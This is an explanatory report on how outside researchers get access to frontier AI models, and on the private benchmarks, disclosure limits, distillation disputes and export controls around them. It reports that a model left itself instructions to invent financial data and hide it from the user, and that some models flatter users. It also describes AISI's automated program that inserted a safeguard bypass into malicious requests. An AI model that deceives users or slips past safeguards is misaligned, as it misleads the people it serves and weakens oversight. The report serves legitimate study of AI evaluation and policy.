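Most academics, journalists and independent researchers have no agreement with a lab. They can buy access like other customers, but labs' terms of service generally forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and a researcher testing for flaws can look much like an attacker. The lab may close her account in the middle of a study. She may also worry about a lawsuit under computer-crime or copyright law, even if the lab would never bring one.

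In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer a safe harbour for good-faith safety research, and more than 100 researchers signed an open letter in support. The legal part of the proposal would commit companies not to sue researchers who followed rules for reporting flaws responsibly, and the technical part would protect those researchers from losing their accounts. To keep attackers from posing as researchers, companies could let universities or other trusted institutions vet applicants. They could also give suspended researchers a fair way to appeal.

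Neither promise can replace the other, because one keeps a researcher's account working and the other protects her from a lawsuit after she publishes. Both would bind only the company that made them, so a prosecutor, or a third party whose system she had damaged, could still take action against her.

The labs' newer programmes help some outside evaluators. Individuals can apply to OpenAI's Daybreak Blue or Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, and Anthropic has a programme for reporting ways around its safeguards. But these programmes are mainly for cybersecurity, and the companies decide who qualifies. A psychologist studying whether a chatbot manipulates lonely users does not obviously qualify for any of them, although her study may require her to provoke the behaviour that the lab's filters are designed to detect.

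An outside evaluator who can't study a closed model could study an open-weight model instead, but the results may not apply to a closed model with different training. The evaluator would need the lab's permission to find out whether they do.

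## Which evaluation tools and safety findings are kept private?

Evaluators who get access to a lab's model may withhold the questions they asked it, the software that ran them, or their findings. The lab usually has a say in what they publish, and it also withholds some of its own safety research.

### Why tests stay private

When a published test ends up in a model's training data, the model may recall an answer instead of working it out, a problem called contamination. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues checked for contamination from GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems. They wrote more than 1,000 new problems of similar style and difficulty, and some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on these. Models that more readily reproduced the GSM8K questions also tended to show larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised the set. The leading models of the time showed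 very small drops, so contamination doesn't explain every high score on a public test.

A model that can browse the web may also find the answers during the test. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks where possible, and advises evaluators to check whether a model can reproduce details of a task before the model tries to solve it.

Evaluators withhold other tests because people could learn something dangerous from them. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about what to do when laboratory work on viruses goes wrong. Its creators reported in 2025 that expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. They did not publish the full set, because answers that could help a virologist rescue a failed experiment could also help somebody trying to grow a dangerous virus.

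In cybersecurity, the testing software can be more dangerous than the test questions. When AISI attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards, it used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build a program that inserted the same bypass into each malicious request and maintained it over long exchanges. The method worked across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. Anyone who obtained the program before OpenAI fixed the weakness could have used it the same way.

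### Shared software and private questions

Much of the software for running tests doesn't reveal what the tests contain. AISI released its own, Inspect, as open-source software in 2024. An evaluator supplies the tasks, a "solver" that determines how the model works on them, and a "scorer" that marks the results. Inspect handles the rest, such as connecting to the model and recording each step. Two organisations can therefore run the same private questions in the same way without publishing them.

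METR used to run its tests on its own system, Vivaria. When it moved to Inspect and enlarged its set of tasks, it announced the change and retested models so that readers would not mistake a difference in the set-up for a difference between models. The set-up can greatly affect results. In AISI's simulated networks, raising a model's token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved its performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. A published score means little without settings like these, which evaluators can usually publish without revealing the tasks.

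A simulated network is harder to share. If AISI published the layout and weaknesses of the simulated network Zero Energy, models could learn how to get through it before AISI tested them.

As a compromise, NIST suggests sharing test answers only on request or making them hard for automated programs to collect. It also encourages evaluators to share transcripts, the records of what a model did during a test, so that others can look for cheating and check that every model faced the same conditions. But transcripts of a private test reveal its questions, so evaluators may have to share them only with people they trust.

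### Who can check a score?

In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems that it kept almost entirely private. The best models could solve about 2% of them. A month later OpenAI said that its o3 model had solved just over 25%. The public did not learn until then that OpenAI had paid for the test.

In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a contractor for Epoch complained that mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the funding. According to Fortune (2025), Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said that the contract had kept Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* adds that the contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work,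 but Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. Epoch asked before the November announcement and received permission only shortly before OpenAI presented o3.

OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's math benchmark, and could read them and most of the solutions. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Google, for example, could have its model tested but could not study the problems as OpenAI could.

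Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material, and one reader of the LessWrong post urged Epoch to get the agreement in writing. An OpenAI researcher also denied that the company had used the problems to guide the development of o3, and there is no public evidence that it did. A promise not to train on the problems would still allow a lab to use them to choose between two versions of a model or to see which areas of mathematics need more work.

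Epoch's remedy was to withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI. It was still finalising that set when it explained this in January 2025, so it could not have used the set to check the o3 result. Fifty problems also allow only a rough check, because a model that can solve a quarter of such problems would get 12 or 13 right on average, but anything from 7 to 18 would be unsurprising. Epoch could have detected that a model had memorised the solutions, but probably not that its score was a few points too high.

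When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got a score of about 10%, lower than OpenAI had reported. OpenAI may have used more computing power, a better set-up or a different selection of problems, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean it misreported its result. But customers could not have discovered the gap if OpenAI alone had held the test.

Keeping a test private can also make its errors harder to find. In June 2026 Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems. Only 12 of the 338 problems in the updated set are public, and mathematicians might have found some of the errors sooner if they could have read the rest. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the set.

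The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI labs, reports that outsiders who repeat a lab's safety tests often find errors in the testing, or find that small changes to a prompt alter the result. But it warns that outsiders may be unable to repeat a test exactly if its methods reveal dangerous information or company secrets. A lab can partly solve this problem by letting an independent organisation hold a test that the lab has never seen. The FrontierMath case shows that the organisation's funding and contract need to be public from the start.

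### OpenAI's review of outside cyber tests

On August 4, 2026, OpenAI announced a review of outside cybersecurity testing, after models had reached real systems during tests run by two of its partners. The review was to cover:

- how OpenAI identifies higher-risk tests and agrees on their scope;
- how it decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards;
- what it expects of testers on isolation, login details, monitoring and conditions for stopping a test;
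- how testers and OpenAI report incidents to each other.

In the announcement, OpenAI described what it intended to examine but set no new rules. It made clear that it wanted more control over the conditions of the riskiest tests.

Greater control has drawbacks. Evaluators sometimes leave the internet connected because a real attacker would have it. Without it, the models in Zero Energy could not download the tools an attacker might use. Extra approvals also take time, and some evaluators have only a few days with a model. Most importantly, OpenAI would decide how demanding a test of its own model could be. It could ease this concern by publishing its criteria in advance, so evaluators could tell whether a refusal followed them.

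OpenAI still wants realistic tests. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a September document in which the company asked for authorised testing under realistic conditions, including how agents deal with access controls and the closed environments meant to contain them. Irregular, one of the two partners, announced in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it was preparing a paper on running cyber tests securely, and OpenAI plans to contribute. Labs and evaluators can publish this kind of advice freely, because a description of a well-isolated test network does not help anyone attack one.

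### What outside testers may publish

Most outside testers sign a confidentiality agreement before they see an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from some of these contracts. Testers may use their work in noncommercial research, but OpenAI must approve each publication in writing. The company says it checks for confidential information and factual errors, but the excerpts do not limit its reasons for refusing.

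The contract language treats the outputs of unreleased models, and any work based on them, as confidential. If an evaluator found that an early version of an OpenAI model lied about its work, and OpenAI corrected the problem before release, she would need permission to describe the lying. She could more easily publish results from the released version, but those might show nothing wrong. One excerpt lifts most confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then OpenAI will probably have replaced the model several times.

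Another excerpt makes the terms of the agreement confidential too, so an evaluator might be unable to explain why her report leaves something out. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the excerpts, which let outsiders see this problem. OpenAI also says it never ties payment to a test's result, and it has approved detailed reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular.

In September 2026 OpenAI set out principles that would give labs time to fix problems before an assessor published them, and let labs request redactions. A delay is sensible when a report describes a working attack. Software companies have long had similar arrangements with people who find security flaws, often letting them publish after a fixed deadline, commonly 90 days. Without a deadline, a lab can keep a flaw from the public for as long as it takes to fix it. Some embedded evaluators have since negotiated better publication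 rights, while the US government's testing centre has stopped publishing reports on particular systems.

### Research that labs hold back

Labs also decide what their own researchers may publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its reviews and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Current and former employees said the company was reluctant to publish work that competitors could use or that made its Gemini model look bad. One said DeepMind had blocked a paper showing Gemini to be less capable or less safe than its rivals. The same person said it had blocked another on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might have looked like an attack on OpenAI. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security weaknesses, and said it routinely published them after giving the affected companies time to fix the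 problems.

An embargo on a new training method mainly protects Google's business. Blocking a paper about a weakness in a model used by millions of people is more serious, because attackers may find the weakness anyway. But the reports relied mostly on unnamed sources and described only a few papers, so they do not show how often this happens.

OpenAI faced a similar accusation about economics. Wired reported in December 2025 that at least two members of the company's economic research team had left over its reluctance to publish unwelcome findings, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was turning into a propaganda arm. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on "hard subjects". The dispute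 was about jobs and the economy rather than safety, but OpenAI reviews both kinds of work.

#### The three dismissals at OpenAI

The main public evidence on safety work from 2026 concerns conversations with outsiders rather than papers. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

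OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said that their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation and that it had dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns. OpenAI did not publish the details, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company can legitimately dismiss someone for leaking secrets, and confidentiality may keep it from describing the leak.

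The three researchers warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni also feared OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. That had not happened by November 16, when OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR. The warning about colleagues is harder to check but plausible, because an employee who does not know which conversation got Korbak fired may avoid all such conversations. OpenAI could reduce this effect by telling its staff exactly what they may discuss with an approved evaluator.

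On September 16, OpenAI published six reports of bad behaviour by its models during training or testing and promised to disclose such cases more systematically. In one case, a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. Incidents can qualify for disclosure even if they cause no harm and are not part of a pattern, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. The reports show that OpenAI publishes some unflattering findings, but it chose the cases itself and said that they did not indicate how often its models behaved this way.

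### What rivals tell each other

A lab can also share a finding with its competitors and nobody else. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about risks from frontier models. The Forum's slides for a government workshop, published as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe what members share:

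| Kind of information | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities and weaknesses | Flaws that people can exploit to make a model unsafe or unreliable | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data |
| Threats | Attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission | Methods of attack, signs of an intrusion |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | Help with biological weapons or advanced hacking |

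If OpenAI finds a jailbreak that also works on Claude, it can use this channel to warn Anthropic without telling attackers. It is less clear where some other safety findings belong. For example, a model may hide its mistakes from users without having been attacked or having gained a dangerous ability, but other labs would still benefit from knowing what kind of training caused this.

Competition law also limits what rivals can discuss. In the United States and the European Union, companies may not make agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, and even exchanging sensitive commercial information, such as future prices or launch plans, can be illegal. A jailbreak is fairly safe to discuss because a warning about it reveals little about a company's commercial plans. A warning about an unreleased model is riskier, since a rival would want to know how the lab trained the model and when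 it will go on sale. Labs would need especially careful legal advice before agreeing to delay their products together, even if they all believed a delay would make the public safer.

The Frontier Model Forum plays no part in mandatory incident reporting. In its slides, the Forum advises governments not to design information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a duty to report. Labs will share less with each other if each warning might start an official investigation. But without that duty, a regulator may never learn about a weakness that every large lab already knows about. The Forum keeps members' warnings within secure channels, so small labs and universities outside it don't receive them. They can read the general guidance it publishes, including a 2025 paper on reporting tiers for biological safety tests.

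### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. They published the results on August 27. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each lab used the other's models through an API, and neither shared its models' weights. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models because those safeguards would have blocked many of the tests.

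Anthropic and OpenAI each found problems in the other's models that were worth taking seriously. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than Claude or o3 to help with simulated misuse, including developing biological weapons. It judged o3 better behaved overall than its own Opus 4. It also found that every model except o3 sometimes flattered users or went along with their delusions.

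OpenAI tested how often models invented facts. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions when they were unsure. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more questions and made more mistakes. The Claude models followed their developer's instructions well when a user asked for something else, but were somewhat worse than OpenAI's reasoning models at resisting jailbreaks.

A rival lab is a useful tester because it has expert staff, a large collection of private tests and no incentive to be lenient. But each lab had designed its tests around its own models, so an unfamiliar model might have done badly for reasons unrelated to safety. All the models were also already on sale, so the tests came too late to influence their release.

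OpenAI and Anthropic called their testing of each other's models a pilot. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, said he would like such testing to happen more regularly. Since then, the two companies' main public promises on outside testing have concerned independent evaluators rather than each other. METR, one such evaluator, has fewer staff and less computing power than OpenAI, but Anthropic can show METR internal documents that it would not show a competitor.

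### Terms of use

During this exercise, the two companies were also in a dispute over access. Wired reported on August 1, 2025, that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's use of Claude because OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's coding tools. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its service to build a competing product or train a competing model. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, which it called standard industry practice.

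OpenAI's terms likewise forbid customers to use its models' outputs to develop competing models. These rules are meant to prevent distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs, but some safety research uses the same method. For example, a university researcher might train a small model on thousands of a large model's answers to find out whether it also picks up the large model's tendency to deceive. The university may not want to compete with anyone, but if she publishes the small model so that others can check her work, a company could use it instead of paying the lab.

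She would also have trouble knowing in advance whether the lab would object. Automated systems may stop her first, since her study would produce the same pattern of requests that labs like Anthropic look for to detect distillation.

Labs make some exceptions. OpenAI's 2023 business terms allowed customers to use outputs to train models that sort or classify data, as long as they did not distribute those models. A company could therefore build a private filter for dangerous requests, but could not publish it for others to use or examine. Customers could also use outputs to fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its service. Neither exception covers the researcher's small model.

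Meta went further with Llama 3.1, an open-weight model released in July 2024. Its licence lets people train other models on Llama's outputs, as long as any such model they distribute has a name beginning with "Llama". The researcher could do her study on Llama without asking anyone, but she would need written permission to learn whether the result also held for Claude or GPT. The labs could help by offering a standard research licence that said which experiments she could run and whether she could publish the trained model.

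## How do restrictions affect competition between labs and between countries?

A lab's customers may include its competitors, or companies that a competitor later buys, and the lab's terms of use let it stop supplying them. Labs and governments also try to keep models from foreign rivals, especially Chinese developers, who can still learn from a model's answers without seeing its weights.

### Cutting off a competitor

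In June 2025, after news reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's supply of Claude with less than a week's notice. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd for his company to sell Claude to OpenAI, and added that Anthropic was short of computing capacity. Windsurf's customers lost access over a deal that fell through in July. Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself that summer, but made an exception for benchmarking and safety tests.

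OpenAI did something similar a year later to Cursor, another coding tool. SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor's maker in August 2026. It paid $60 billion in shares, according to Shah and Kalia (2026). On August 28 OpenAI gave notice that it would end Cursor's contract and would not provide Cursor with any future OpenAI models. It proposed November 12 as the shutoff date.

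OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would obey its terms. It said X had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk took over, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI could cancel only within a limited time after Cursor changed hands, so it could not wait to see how SpaceX behaved.

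OpenAI also had a commercial reason, which it did not mention. It sells its own coding agent, Codex, which competes with Cursor. *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), an analysis by the market research firm IDC, says the decision turns access to models into a competitive tool. Developers could still use OpenAI's existing models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly, but Cursor could no longer sell a package that included OpenAI's models.

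Nobody has published a good estimate of what early access to a new model is worth. OpenAI's August test gives some idea for cybersecurity. Daybreak Red's specialised model completed nearly all of the advanced requests, while the general model with standard safeguards completed almost none. A security firm with the specialised model can sell services that a rival with the general model cannot, and it can start building products before the rival has tried the specialised model. The advantage shrinks when a competing lab releases a similar model.

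In July 2024 the European Commission, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission warned jointly that a few companies might use their control of chips, computing power, data and expertise to hold back competitors. They also called for fair dealing by firms with market power. They were discussing the industry in general and did not say how a lab should choose the first users of a model.

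Companies are usually free to choose their customers. A refusal to sell is more likely to break competition law when the seller is dominant and buyers have no good substitute. Cursor would struggle to make that case while several labs sell strong coding models. A security company refused access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 had a stronger case, because Anthropic itself did not expect comparable models for months. But Anthropic could answer that it limited access for safety, and a court or regulator would have to decide whether the limits were wider than safety required.

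### Distillation as a way around withheld weights

A developer that cannot get a model's weights can still distil it, which means using its outputs to train a weaker model. The developer can train the weaker model to copy the stronger model's answers, have the stronger model write practice tasks, or have it grade the weaker model's attempts so that training rewards the better ones. The stronger model's written reasoning is especially useful because it shows the weaker model how to reach an answer, so labs often show customers only a summary of it.

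Labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones, but they object when competitors distil those models without permission. In February 2026, Reuters described a memo in which OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs. Just Security noted that Google had also reported attempts to extract abilities from its Gemini models.

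Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. It made its first accusations in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), against three Chinese companies that had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote to US lawmakers about Alibaba in June. Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) in September.

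| When Anthropic made the accusation | Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | Not given | Over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
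| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |

The two Alibaba figures overlap, so adding them would double-count some activity. The totals are much higher in September than in February, but Anthropic may also have become better at finding this activity. Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot allegedly did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days.

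Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model, and told a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from changes to the model's architecture. Others say the accusers have little right to complain. Computer Weekly noted that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books it used to train Claude. A memo from Shanghai's Fudan University (2026) noted that Anthropic had also used its February accusations to argue for US chip controls.

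Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with these companies and has long supported chip controls. Outsiders also can't inspect the account records behind its accusations. But Helen Toner, a researcher on US-Chinese competition and a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee in April that there was "strong evidence" of Chinese companies distilling American models (Toner (2026)).

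In November, people familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot told Reuters that American defences against distillation had slowed both companies down, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. One said that Moonshot had switched to distilling models from Google and Meta because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use. The sources were unnamed, but their account is further evidence that the companies were distilling American models, since better defences probably wouldn't have slowed them down otherwise.

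It is less clear how much distillation helped. The number of exchanges does not show how many a company used for training, or how much its model improved. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected. It also argues that Chinese progress does not prove chip controls have failed, because much of that progress came from American models. That could be true of coding and reasoning skills but not of a model as a whole, because a developer still needs a capable model to train on the answers.

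#### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled companies

In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on sales in China to companies elsewhere that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from countries it does not serve. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore cannot become a customer, even if all its staff and users are there.

The ban has not kept Claude out of China. Uren describes a grey market in which resellers open accounts in bulk, get past identity checks and pass on requests from Chinese users, often for 70% to 90% less than the official price. Many of the buyers are students, professors and programmers with no interest in distillation. Some resellers keep the users' exchanges with Claude and sell them to AI developers, which partly explains the low prices. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed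 distillation with ordinary requests.

Uren expects US efforts against this market to have little effect because it is so profitable. In his view, the June order on Fable and Mythos would probably have stopped distillation of those models, but only because it stopped nearly everyone from using them. He thinks penalties on particular companies would be a better deterrent, but doubts the US would risk its relations with China to impose them.

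Tiered access seems to protect better against distillation. In September Anthropic reported that every distillation campaign it had found since February had targeted models on general sale. It had seen no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only approved organisations could use. A grey-market reseller can invent thousands of ordinary customers much more easily than it can invent one power company. But a lab can protect a model this way only if it is willing to withhold it from most paying customers, and Fable 5, built on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, was on general sale.

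### How large is the lead?

The US testing centre CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI (2026) tested the model in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results using a method that examiners developed to compare students who have answered different questions.

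The method gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty and higher when ability exceeds it. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, weighting each field equally. DeepSeek V4's estimated ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

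On CAISI's scale, 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, the method predicts that DeepSeek V4 will solve it about 7% of the time. The gap was much narrower on some tests than on others:

| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 90% |
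| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% (partly estimated) |

DeepSeek mostly chose tests on which its model did well. CAISI calculated that DeepSeek's published results would put V4 level with American models only two months old. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek itself estimated a longer lag of three to six months.

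CAISI is part of a government that wants to show a lead, but it chose its tests before seeing the results. The large gaps on private tests may mean that DeepSeek's model was trained on material from the public ones. They may also mean that the model is weaker at long tasks that require using tools, since PortBench and the hacking challenges both involve such tasks.

Other estimates are lower. Epoch AI has put the gap between open and closed models at about four months, but this differs from the gap between the US and China, because an American company could close the open-closed gap by publishing a strong open model, without any change in China's position. In July CAISI judged GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.6, which Mondaq describes as about six months older. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, so the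 releases were a little over four months apart. Some of the disagreement between estimates comes from the choice of dates.

These estimates also leave out models that the public cannot use. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 in April, Anthropic was already giving Mythos Preview to selected organisations. American labs' lead in the models they had built was therefore probably longer than eight months, and longer than their lead in the models an ordinary customer could buy.

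### Customers after the June cut-off

Foreign customers learned in June 2026 that the US government could take away a model they were paying for. At the G7 summit that month, French president Emmanuel Macron raised the issue at a lunch with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. He warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, it would harm the economies that relied on American AI and the American companies.

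Many governments would like a domestic model for this reason. The EU, several Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea are paying for data centres or national AI programmes. Most of these programmes began before June, so they don't show how much the cut-off changed. They also rely on the United States and China, the two countries they are meant to provide independence from. Mondaq reports that those two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop frontier models. The United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore moved its main national model to Qwen. South Korea reportedly dropped the internet company Naver from its national programme for using components that others had trained.

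A government that builds on downloaded weights gains some protection, because no foreign official can delete its copy. But it still depends on the original developer for the next version, and usually on American chips.

A quicker option for businesses is to use Chinese models. In mid-2026, these accounted for roughly 61% of the tokens processed on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use many companies' models through one account. Alibaba's Qwen models had also passed a billion downloads.

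The OpenRouter figure is easy to misread:

- It leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, companies that buy from a lab or a large cloud provider, and anyone who runs a model on their own machines. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who find it easy to switch and have reason to look for low prices.
- Tokens are a measure of text, not of money. A developer might send millions of routine requests to a cheap model and a few difficult ones to an expensive model.
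- Companies outside China can host an open-weight Chinese model, so the Chinese developer may earn nothing from its use.
- A single figure for mid-2026 doesn't show whether use rose after June 12.

Price probably explains much of the demand for Chinese models. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match for its ability and price, on five of seven benchmarks. The difference ranged from 53% less to 41% more. A company might choose DeepSeek on price alone. If it fears another cut-off, it also has a reason to keep a Chinese model as a backup, though a backup would hardly show up in a count of tokens.

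### China's own export controls

Companies that turn to Chinese models may also face restrictions from Beijing. In July 2026 Business Standard reported that China's commerce ministry had met technology companies to discuss restricting exports of their best models. Chinese officials had already blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded developer of AI agents.

On October 16 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. The proposal would ban exports of six and require licences for the other 17, according to a guide by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The bans would cover some kinds of hacking software, as well as models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" (Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026)). The stated aims are to prevent misuse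 and keep AI under human control (The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026)).

Under the draft, a developer would need a licence to export a large model's weights, source code or training techniques if the model met any one of three conditions. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) examined how many models each would affect:

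| Condition | Models affected in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training took at least 10²⁶ operations | Probably none; the largest Chinese training runs used about a fifth of this |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 |
| Among the world's top ten on a recognised measure | Uncertain, because the draft names no ranking and accepts many measures, including how much people use a model |

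The first condition uses the same threshold as the abandoned US control on model weights. The second is a better fit for Chinese developers, because many of them save computing power by building models that use only a small part of their parameters for each token. A count of training operations therefore understates these models' capabilities. A developer could avoid the second condition by making a slightly smaller model, but might still meet the third.

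Like the American control, the draft would not restrict hosted access, so a company in Brazil could keep using a Chinese model through a website or an API. Copying the same model to a server in Brazil would count as an export, although Chinese companies that used their own overseas servers might get a licence automatically. Weights that are already public would be exempt.

It is less certain how the rules will treat new open-weight models, because the exemption covers technology that is already public and an unreleased model is not. The ministry promised simpler procedures for open-source exports, including automatic licences. ChinaTalk points out that developers have a reason to publish their largest models before the rules become final. CNews' *Китай ограничит вывоз технологий* (2026), a Russian report, suggests that some companies may need to maintain separate versions of a model for China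 and for foreign customers.

One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Since October 16, companies have had to register before transferring any of the listed technologies abroad, including under deals already in progress. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open releases and overseas licensing. That suggests officials did not mean to end open releases, at least for these two companies.

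The public could comment on the rest of the draft until November 15. CNews, citing Reuters, reported that the government might approve it by the end of the year. On December 3, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described it as a proposal in its summary, *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

### Do restrictions protect the lead or give it away?

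Supporters of US controls say the controls keep Chinese developers behind. The most direct evidence is the November report on Z.ai and Moonshot. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month, but the release was delayed. One source blamed the delay partly on defences against distillation and said the new US limits on renting chips abroad could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expected the gap between its major models to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

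Defences against distillation and limits on computing power affect different stages of development. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, explained that defences against distillation mainly slow updates to existing models, because developers use other models' answers late in training. Limits on computing power have more effect on the long first stage, which determines how good the next generation can be. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, treats distillation as one way Chinese developers try to make up for their shortage of chips. If that is right, each restriction makes the other more effective.

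But these are delays of months, and the companies are already adapting. Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in November and claims that a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. Z.ai and DeepSeek are also working with Huawei to train on Chinese chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for finding out whether systems built on these chips can handle long training runs. If they can, American restrictions will have helped create a competitor to Nvidia.

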